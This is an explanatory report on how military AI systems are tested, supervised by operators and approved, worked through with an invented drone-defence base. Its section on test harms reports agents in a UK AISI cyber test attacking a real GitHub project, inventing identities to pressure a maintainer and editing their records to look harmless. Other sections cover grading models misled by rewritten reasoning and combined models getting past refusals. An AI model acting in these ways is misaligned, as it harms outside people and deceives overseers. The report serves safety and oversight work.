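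The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The testers saw no false alarms in 5,000 passes without a low sun, which rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,700 in those conditions. Since 99% of real passes are of this kind, the true overall rate could be more than ten times the estimate. About 60,000 such passes without a false alarm would lower that limit to 1 in 20,000, and running them would take only more computer time. The estimate also assumes that 1% of aircraft pass with a low sun. If the figure is actually 3%, because the flying club likes evening flights, the estimate becomes 1 in 6,700. An accurate weighted sample depends on knowing how often each condition occurs, which the testers can learn from the flying club's logbook.

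#### Forecasting from smaller samples

With language models, testers can sometimes also measure how close a model came to a bad answer that it didn't give. A model chooses its words by probability, so testers can calculate how likely a particular bad answer was, or estimate this by asking the same question many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest such probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

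Suppose the base uses a language model to summarise reports, and the testers want to know how often it will invent a launch site. Among 100 questions, the one most likely to produce an invented site has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of doing so. The highest chance rises to 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 questions, and to 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 questions. If the pattern holds, one of the next million questions will produce an invented site about once every 100 times someone asks it.

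The forecast assumes that later questions resemble those in the test, so it may not hold for a new kind of operation or a document that an opponent has planted. It also covers only the bad answers that the testers thought to look for.

### How simulators mislead

A simulator contains only what its makers knew to include. If it gives the learned model a perfect path for every object, the paths of a drone and a light aircraft will never merge in testing, so more searching won't reveal that they can. Its images may also be too clean, so a model that does well on simulated haze can do badly on real dust. The model can also learn to rely on a quirk in how the simulator draws aircraft.

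Simulators can produce failures that would not occur in reality. A program that searches for failures will exploit any simulator flaw that brings it closer to finding one, such as an aircraft that flickers when it crosses the edge of a cloud. Developers might then spend weeks on a problem that the real system doesn't have. Simulators can also rank threats in the wrong order, as happened with the printed patterns that hide cars from aerial cameras.

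Some simulations leave out the most important cases by design. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal a crash that only a driverless car would cause, because the police records contained no such crash.

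The testers at the base can check their simulator against reality before they rely on it. They recreate 200 recorded real passes in the simulator and compare the model's scores on the real and simulated versions. If the scores differ widely at dusk, simulated results at dusk are unreliable. The testers can also hire a light aircraft and fly the worst cases the search has found, with the interceptors disarmed. Agreement on ordinary passes is some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate for extreme passes, which are the reason for having it.

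### Field trials with operators and opposition

Only a trial with real equipment tests the whole system, including the crew, the radios and the telephone to the control tower. Such trials are expensive, so they are usually too short to measure failure rates precisely. If a crew handles 20 staged attacks without a mistake, the testers can be 95% confident only that the crew fails less than 14% of the time. Field trials are better at showing that a particular fault can occur. Years before the shootdowns in Iraq, operational tests of Patriot showed that it tended to misclassify aircraft.

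A crowded test schedule can make operators look better than they are. Suppose the testers fly 50 drones and 50 harmless objects past the base in a day. With the system's original error rates, about 99% of the alarms would be correct, compared with only half in service. The operators would learn to expect alarms to be nearly always right, so the trial wouldn't show how they behave after two quiet weeks of seeing mostly birds. A better trial would last for weeks, with hostile drones as rare as they are in service and no warning to the operators when one is coming.

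The opposing team should choose when and how to attack, including when the crew is tired or busy. If the defenders have read the attack script beforehand, the trial tests their memory rather than their ability to respond to an unexpected attack. Commanders may dislike giving the opposing team this freedom, because a trial in which the defenders lose can make the programme look like a failure.

### AI agents in command and control

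All of these methods assume that testers can define a single trial. That is harder with an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools and a memory to pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. Agent Network is meant to use agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines 240 testing practices from American, British and NATO documents, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight.

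Conventional testing assumes that repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process. But an agent's first step affects its second, so a small variation early on can lead to a completely different plan. In one scenario, two staffs give the same planning software the same problem and get different options, though neither has made an error. Testers therefore have to run each case many times and report the spread, because a single run can be badly misleading. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

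Another assumption is that testers know the inputs beforehand, but an agent chooses which databases and sensors to consult. If the testers add fog to a scenario, the agent may switch to different sources, and they can't easily tell whether the fog or the switch changed the result.

The most dangerous assumption may be that old evidence stays valid until somebody changes the software. Suppose the base uses an agent that keeps notes on past tracks. In March it records that slow objects from the east at dusk are storks, so in June it gives little attention to a slow drone approaching from the same direction at dusk. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

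Testing agents separately doesn't show how they will behave together. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. Combinations of agents can also fail without an attacker. For example, three agents might produce supply, strike and intelligence plans that are each sound on their own but assume the troops are in different places.

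Richard and colleagues do not conclude that testing agents is pointless. They think testers can still support narrower claims:

- The agent does one defined job in stated conditions.
- Its steps were acceptable as well as its final answer.
- Separate software checks certain actions against fixed rules before they take effect.
- Its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount.

The second of these takes a lot of work to check, because someone has to read long records of what the agent did. Testers can have another language model read them, but that model needs testing too. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the grading model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

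Richard and colleagues base their argument on comparing documents with the known properties of agents, and did no tests of their own. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and that many of the methods they recommend are untried in command and control. But the problems with memory and with inputs that agents choose themselves follow from how agents work, so a supplier who says these problems don't apply should have to show why.

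### When the test does the harm

A test exposes people to a system when its makers know least about it. In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The press first suspected the gun's computer, but the defence ministry later blamed an undetected mechanical failure. Although this was a training exercise and not a trial of a new weapon, the lesson also applies to testing. A solid stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people would have protected the soldiers whether the fault was mechanical or in the software.

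In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cyber-security challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

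In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused real-world harm.

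AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber-attacks, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, when data left through a network that disguises its origin. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

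It is unclear whether the agent understood that it was targeting real developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but reports that it also seems to have decided the developers were part of the exercise. This uncertainty has limited bearing on the safety of a test, because the maintainer would have received the same malicious code either way.

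Judging by the figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's failure rate. One agent left public instructions and account details that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Anthropic's models also reached real systems in tests where everyone believed they couldn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three incidents in which a misconfiguration at an outside testing company left Claude models connected to the internet. A fuller assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents, and in all of them Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as serious. A tester could have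 found the misconfiguration in a minute by trying to open an outside web page before the first run.

#### Precautions

Testers can do a hazard analysis of the test itself, as they would for the weapon, and choose barriers that work even if the system does the worst thing it can:

| What could go wrong in a test at the base | Barrier that doesn't depend on the system |
|---|---|
| An interceptor turns towards people | Nobody within its full range, and a safety officer with a separate radio link to destroy it |
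| The system fires at a passing aircraft | Closed airspace, and no live interceptor on the launcher until a separate radar shows that the sky is clear |
| A test command reaches a live interceptor | Live and dummy interceptors never at the launch site together |
| A software agent contacts real people | A network with no outside connection, or one that allows only listed addresses, which a tester tries to break out of first |

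Running the tests in order of increasing danger also helps. The team can begin with recordings, move on to live traffic with the interceptors disarmed, then fire dummies, and finally fire live interceptors at a drone over empty ground. Each stage may reveal a fault before it can hurt anyone. Someone has to watch the later stages as they happen, with the authority and the means to stop them. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

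Strict precautions can limit what a test reveals. If AISI had cut off internet access, the agents could not have attacked anyone, but AISI might not have learned that they would try. A fake GitHub with invented maintainers would partly solve this, though a capable agent may notice that it is fake and behave differently. AISI has decided to control more finely what agents can reach, and will require testers to justify internet access each time. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The base could make the same mistake by keeping its old safety distance after fitting a faster interceptor.

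### Retesting after an update

The base can't repeat a 30-month trial for every update, but it can reuse the sensor recordings from the first trial if it has kept them. A new version of the model can process all 29,956 harmless tracks in a day or so, and testers can then compare its labels with the old version's. If only the alarm threshold has changed, they can apply the new threshold to the old scores without running the model again.

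How much of the old evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Change | Evidence that may survive | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | Recordings and scores | Count misses and false alarms at the new threshold |
| Retrained model | Recordings | Run both versions on all of them, then a period disarmed |
| New camera | Results for the radar and interceptor | Collect new recordings and test the model again |
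| Faster interceptor | Labels on recorded tracks | Safety distances, time to cancel, live firing over empty ground |
| Agent's memory has grown | Results for the original configuration | Compare it with a copy in its original state |

For the last case, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the originally approved agent and periodically giving it and the live agent the same sample of live inputs. A widening difference in their answers would show that the live agent's memory had changed its behaviour, even with no update on record. The difference alone doesn't show which version is right. They also recommend agreeing in advance which changes the supplier may make without a new approval, as American regulators do for some medical devices, and giving test results an expiry date and an owner.

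If developers see which recorded tracks a version got wrong, they will fix those errors, and the next version's score on the same recordings will overstate how well it handles new traffic. The testers need to keep some recordings secret and add fresh ones each month. Testing more versions also makes a lucky pass more likely. A version exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing the 29,956-track test on fresh data, but if a supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reviewers should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

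A recording also can't show how a pilot would react to the new software's behaviour. If the software tells the interceptor to turn earlier, a real pilot might see the turn and swerve, but the pilot in the recording will fly straight on. Any update that changes what the system does, and not only what it recognises, therefore needs some new flights.

### Who does the testing

The developers who know a system best are also the people who most want it to pass. In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that oversees the armed services' tests under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size, saying that some of its work was redundant.

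In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic settings and against opponents who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's money by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

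The services conduct most of the tests themselves, so they could run as many trials with a smaller office. But fewer people outside the programmes would be able to ask whether drones were as rare in a trial as they are in real conditions, or how many earlier versions failed. Answering these questions takes time and expertise, and AI agents will raise harder ones. If the bill passes and the cut goes through, the office will probably have to choose a few systems to examine properly and rely on the services' own accounts of the rest.

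The same draft would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could use it to recreate cases that no simulator designer would have imagined. To calculate failure rates, they would also need the services to report operations in which nothing went wrong.

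## Human supervision as a safeguard

Testing can't show that the invented base's system is safe for light aircraft, because too few of them fly past. The base therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, usually a person who approves each engagement or can stop it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a statement that Admiral Brad Cooper posted in March 2026, during the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI tools can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but the human decision prevents accidents only if people still have time to check whether the recommendation is right.

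The base's system raises 9.9 false alarms a month. An operator who catches 90% of them lets through about one, while a tired or rushed operator who catches only half lets through about five. A human makes the final decision in both cases, so an assessor learns very little from knowing that there is a human.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person can supervise a weapon in three ways. They can approve each engagement before the system fires, veto engagements it would otherwise carry out, or set limits in advance and let it fire by itself within them.

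Approval and veto differ most when the operator is too busy to respond. Suppose the operator at the base responds in time to 80% of alarms. When they respond, they catch 90% of the false alarms and let the system engage every real drone.

| Arrangement | Harmless objects engaged a month | Flagged drones not engaged a month |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each engagement | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Operator has a veto | 2.8 | 0 |

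A veto therefore protects the base but puts passing aircraft at greater risk, and approval does the reverse. The commander has to decide which mistake would be worse, and the answer may change during an attack.

Limits set in advance work no matter how tired the operator is. If the system may fire by itself only at night, and the flying club never flies at night, the flying instructor is safe, though the system might still hit birds. But somebody has to predict the conditions correctly. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a judgement made before an autonomous weapon is switched on can become out of date if the surroundings change or the weapon stays active for a long time. For example, an air ambulance might cross the base's airspace at two in the morning.

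People can also make more of the difficult decisions in advance, even if they still make the final one themselves. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, describes how the international force in Afghanistan did this under General Stanley McChrystal. Planners prepared alternatives to artillery and air strikes, positioned snipers beforehand, and spent more effort on learning what normal daily life looked like. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, and Lewis thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. The force changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

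### Why the reviewer and the machine make the same mistakes

It is tempting to multiply the model's error rate by the operator's. Suppose that in a training room, the operator mistakes 10% of harmless objects for drones. The model flags 1% of harmless objects, so the two together would seem to be wrong about 0.1% of them, or one a month. But the correct calculation is:

Share of harmless objects engaged = share the model flags × share of those flagged objects that the operator accepts

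The only harmless objects that the operator on duty reviews are those the model flagged, which are probably the birds and aircraft that look most like drones. If the operator mistakes half of these for drones, the base engages five harmless objects a month. The same person, working just as carefully, can therefore catch 90% of errors in the training room but only 50% in the control room.

One reason an operator may miss a model's error is that both often use the same data. Haze that blurs the camera image blurs it for both. If a database lists a building under its former use, as press accounts of the Minab strike suggest, an analyst who checks the model's recommendation against that database will find that the two agree.

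The label can also influence the operator, because an ambiguous grey shape looks more like a drone when it is marked with a red symbol. Hiding the label until the operator has recorded their own judgement would remove this influence, but the operator would still need a different source of information to identify a shape that is unclear in the image.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found something similar among 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources. After judging whether the citations supported that answer, they could change their own. Overall, the model's help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%.

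When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Checking the model's answer against the citations gave little protection because the software had supplied both. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

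A reviewer also can't correct what the system never shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one of several visible options, from cases in which the other options never appear. At the base, if the model labels a hostile drone as a bird, it raises no alarm, so the operator has nothing to approve or reject.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

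Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

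Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving advice from an AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore make people more likely to follow its advice. But the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures don't show how often the AI misled people.

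Participants who were more skilled at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. This suggests that operators should learn to recognise drones without the model's help before they start supervising it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians followed wrong advice from the AI. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

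Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reassuring test certificate might make operators check less carefully.

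Other research gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is encouraging for trained crews, although the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust the system.

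A more accurate model may also make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the base's system met its target, only about one alarm in 100 would be false, and an operator might get used to approving everything. If the share of false alarms the operator caught fell from 90% to 50%, the base would engage about 0.6 harmless objects a year, compared with 12 under the original model and the more careful operator. The better model is still well worth having, but the operator adds less protection than the commander might expect.

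### Experiments on rejecting sound advice

People also reject advice from algorithms they should follow, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. At the base, this would mean letting a hostile drone through after the model had correctly identified it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is one of the few studies of serving personnel. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, and the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer rather than from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would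 cause a lot of harm to bystanders, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

These results are a good reason not to assume that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to spot a bad recommendation. An explanation that makes people more willing to approve sound recommendations could also make them more willing to approve bad ones.

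*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both kinds of error, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. Even if every override of wrong advice had produced a correct answer, people and AI together would have been right only 64% of the time, less often than the AI alone. An operator with the same override rates at the base would engage about six harmless objects a month and fail to engage nearly three real drones.

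The physicians were better at telling good advice from bad, but they too rejected a lot of sound advice. When they were wrong at first and the language model was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. However, their trial counts suggest this figure includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it probably overstates the problem.

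The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. An operator at the base, who sees distant objects mainly through a screen, would have less reason to be confident.

### Whether decision support is safer than an autonomous weapon

With a decision-support system, a person has to act before anyone is harmed, which makes these systems seem safer than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun, who compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, argue that the actual risk also depends on where the system is used, what it is connected to, and who may authorise force and how. For example, some experimental decision-support systems connect directly to fire control and can point a weapon at the target for the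 operator, so there is one fewer step at which somebody might notice a mistake.

Speed can cancel out the benefit of review even if the reviewers remain just as careful. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If 5% of the targets are wrong in each case and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the human-led process would let through one wrong target every two years and the AI system 91 a year. In practice, reviewers with 50 targets a day would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

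Evidence about how quickly people approve targets in war is disputed. CIGI's *AI at War* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The investigation reported that people often approved Lavender's suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite an error rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. Records of how long each review took and what the reviewer looked at could help settle the dispute.

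Requiring a human decision therefore makes decision support safer than an autonomous weapon only if the person can tell when the software is wrong and has time to act. Otherwise, an autonomous weapon with narrow limits may be safer. If the base's system fired by itself only at night, it might hit more birds than a system with a rushed operator, but it would be less likely to kill the flying instructor.

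### Designing the operator's job

#### Evidence that could contradict the model

The screen should show the operator information that the model didn't use, such as a separate camera feed and the control tower's current list of flights. When there is time, it should also ask for the operator's own judgement before revealing the model's label. The physicians and the participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, so those results may understate the influence of a label that is visible from the start.

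Research on other additions to the screen is less consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites findings that showing a model's uncertainty helps people recognise unreliable advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, however, richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. One possible reason for the difference is that an explanation generated by a model can repeat the model's mistake, while a second camera is more likely to reveal it. Uncertainty scores are useful only if they are accurate, so developers need to check their calibration first.

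The screen should show how old each target record is, just as it should for the airspace feed. It should use the date somebody last confirmed what was at the site, because the date the software last copied the file would make an old record look new.

#### Time and workload

Designers can work out how much time the operator will have. Suppose the radar detects a drone 4 km from the fence, flying towards it at 20 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 200 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to classify the drone, and the interceptor has to launch at least 70 seconds before the drone reaches the fence. This leaves the operator 120 seconds. If looking through the separate camera takes 20 seconds and calling the tower takes 40, the operator has time to make both checks on two objects.

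But the base's statement of intended use requires it to handle three drones at once. The base therefore needs a second operator, a longer-range radar or a quicker way to reach the tower. Without one of these, the operator will have to guess about the third drone. The designers should also decide what happens when there are more drones than the operator can check, because a backlog of alarms on the screen encourages people to approve them quickly.

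Cutting staff can increase the workload of those who remain. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a U.S. Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person is now responsible for 100 times as much of it. Before cutting staff, commanders need to find out which errors those people used to catch, and who or what will catch them now.

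Operators also need the authority to question or override a system's recommendations, particularly when time is short, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. Formal authority may not be enough. If a commander demands an explanation for every alarm an operator rejects but never for one they approve, operators will learn to approve alarms.

#### Practice with seeded errors

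If the model is good, operators will rarely see it make a mistake, so trainers need to create some. At the base, they could show a recorded bird labelled "drone" on the operator's screen without warning. They should also insert correctly labelled drones, or the operator may learn to reject anything unusual. The software must block launches at the inserted tracks and remove them immediately if a real attack begins.

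Errors planted to test operators should resemble the ones the model really makes. A misidentified light aircraft in haze, shown beside an out-of-date flight list, tests whether operators use the other evidence on the screen, whereas an obvious seagull only tests whether they are paying attention.

### Measuring whether supervision works

A count of rejected alarms is a poor measure of supervision. Suppose that two operators at the base each review 40 seeded false alarms and 40 seeded drones:

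| Operator | False alarms rejected | Drones rejected | Share of all alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 50% |
| B | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 50% |

Both operators reject half the alarms, but B does no better than chance. The base needs to measure the two rates separately. To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of false alarms, testers need to see the operator catch 29 in a row. If the system met its target of about 1.2 false alarms a year, 29 would take 24 years to occur in normal operation, so seeded errors are useful for measurement as well as for practice.

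Testers can also find out why an operator misses errors by showing similar sets of alarms with the model's label hidden, with the label visible, and with both the label and a separate camera feed. If the operator catches fewer errors when the label is visible, the label is influencing their judgement. If they catch more when the second camera is added, the original image probably contributed to the missed errors. Comparing these results with the model's performance without an operator shows whether the operator is preventing accidents or only adding delay.

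The testers should repeat the measurements at the end of a long shift and with several objects on the screen. If an operator catches 90% of false alarms at 10 a.m. and 50% at 4 a.m. the next morning, the base can shorten the shifts, add a second operator for the early hours, or restrict what the system may engage at that time.

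## Approving, limiting and monitoring a system in use

After testers have measured the model and its operators, an official has to decide whether the invented base's system may fire, within what limits, and what would make them withdraw permission. The official has probably not read most of the test reports, so they need a safety case, which is meant to arrange the results as an argument with its weak points visible.

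### A safety case for the base

A safety case starts with one claim and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. Suppose the base and the civil aviation authority have agreed that the system should expose no outsider to more than a 1-in-10,000 risk of death in a year. The top claim is that the system stays below this ceiling when the base uses it as intended. Part of the case might look like this:

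| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags at most 1 light aircraft in 10,000 | Simulated passes, weighted using the flying club's logbook, and flights by hired aircraft | A new type of aircraft, or light that the simulator draws badly |
| The system holds fire when air traffic control reports a light aircraft nearby | Tests of the lock, and a year of logs showing that the link is down 1% of the time | Outages that coincide with the model's errors |
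| Nothing falls on the village | The mechanical stop, and live firings in measured wind | An interceptor with a longer range |
| The base uses the system only for its stated purpose | A monthly comparison of the logs with the statement of intended use | An order to protect the nearby road |

The first two claims determine the flying instructor's risk. It is about 1 in 17,000 a year if the model's errors and the link's outages are independent, but about 1 in 340, nearly thirty times the ceiling, if storms cause both. The approval therefore depends on whether the link tends to fail in the same weather that blurs the camera. Somebody can check this by comparing the link's log with weather records, but might not think to without the safety case.

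Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them already believe the system is safe. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. The right-hand column of the table offers some protection against this kind of assumption, especially if someone outside the programme fills it in.

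### The legal review

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the U.S. Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews, under both domestic and international law, when it buys or modifies a weapon with autonomous functions.

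Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. A technical description and some firing trials may answer the last question for a rifle. If the weapon relies on a learned model, the answer depends on error rates that change with the surroundings. The base's lawyers would need the false alarm rate for light aircraft, the area where wreckage could fall, the results of the operators' trials, and the conditions in which testers obtained this information.

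The lawyers would also need the base's definition of a target, which covers a hobbyist's stray drone. In war, that drone is civilian property, which the base may not deliberately attack. They might therefore approve the system only if an operator looks for signs of a weapon when time allows. In peacetime they would also have to consider domestic law on destroying aircraft. Each of these conditions belongs in the operating limits, because an operator is unlikely to read the legal opinion.

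### Senior review in the United States

Some American autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

The first review mostly covers the design and plans. Officials check that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They check that the design and the way of using it allow for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require completed tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, clear procedures for switching functions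 off, and a full legal review. A monitoring scheme must also be in place to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way people use the weapon.

Both reviews require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That principle is reasonable, but it gives reviewers no standard by which to reject a design. A measure such as the share of deliberately planted errors that operators catch would be more useful.

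#### Who is exempt

Many weapons never reach the three officials. The base's system might or might not, depending on how the base uses it:

| Use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator approves every engagement, and there is no automatic mode | No |
| It fires by itself at attacking drones, and an operator can stop it in time | No |
| It jams drones by itself and has no interceptors | No |
| It fires by itself at night with nobody supervising | Yes |
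| It fires by itself at a drone filming the base from 5 km away | Probably, because filming may not count as an attack |

The exemption in the second row covers supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the intended targets are objects and not people. It is justified because such attacks leave little time to respond and put the defenders' lives at stake. But it depends on the intended target, regardless of who else is in the air. Aegis defending its own ship and Patriot defending a base would probably qualify, and these systems were involved in the accidents of 1988 and 2003.

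An exempt weapon still needs testing, monitoring and a legal review. The programme should record why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use it outside the exemption without approval, but this rule may become harder to keep. ExecutiveGov reports that guidance signed in December 2025 lets American commanders act against drones beyond the boundary of their installation, and treats unauthorised flights as a surveillance threat before they cross that boundary. If a commander followed this guidance with the base's system in automatic mode, its use could move from the second row of the table to the last without any change to the software.

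The directive has other gaps. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. A prototype could therefore be mostly designed before its first review.

#### The British alternative

Britain's rules are broader. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the department and throughout each system's life, so it covers software that ranks targets as well as missiles that choose them. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval.

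This avoids the American difficulty of deciding whether software counts as a weapon, which matters for a system like Maven. It also relies more on an honest estimate of risk. A British team that underestimates its project's risk could keep the decision at too low a level, whereas an American team with an unsupervised weapon has to go to the three officials regardless of its risk estimate. It would be better to combine the two approaches, with fixed triggers for a few dangerous uses and a risk-based review for everything else.

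#### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the American directive, and ordered a review of it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the public rules are still those of 2023.

Annual review would be a considerable change for a policy that went more than ten years between its first and second versions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, welcomes the fixed schedule but argues that the update must also extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The proposed definition would probably still exclude software that only recommends targets to a person, because it covers only software that can engage targets without further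 human action.

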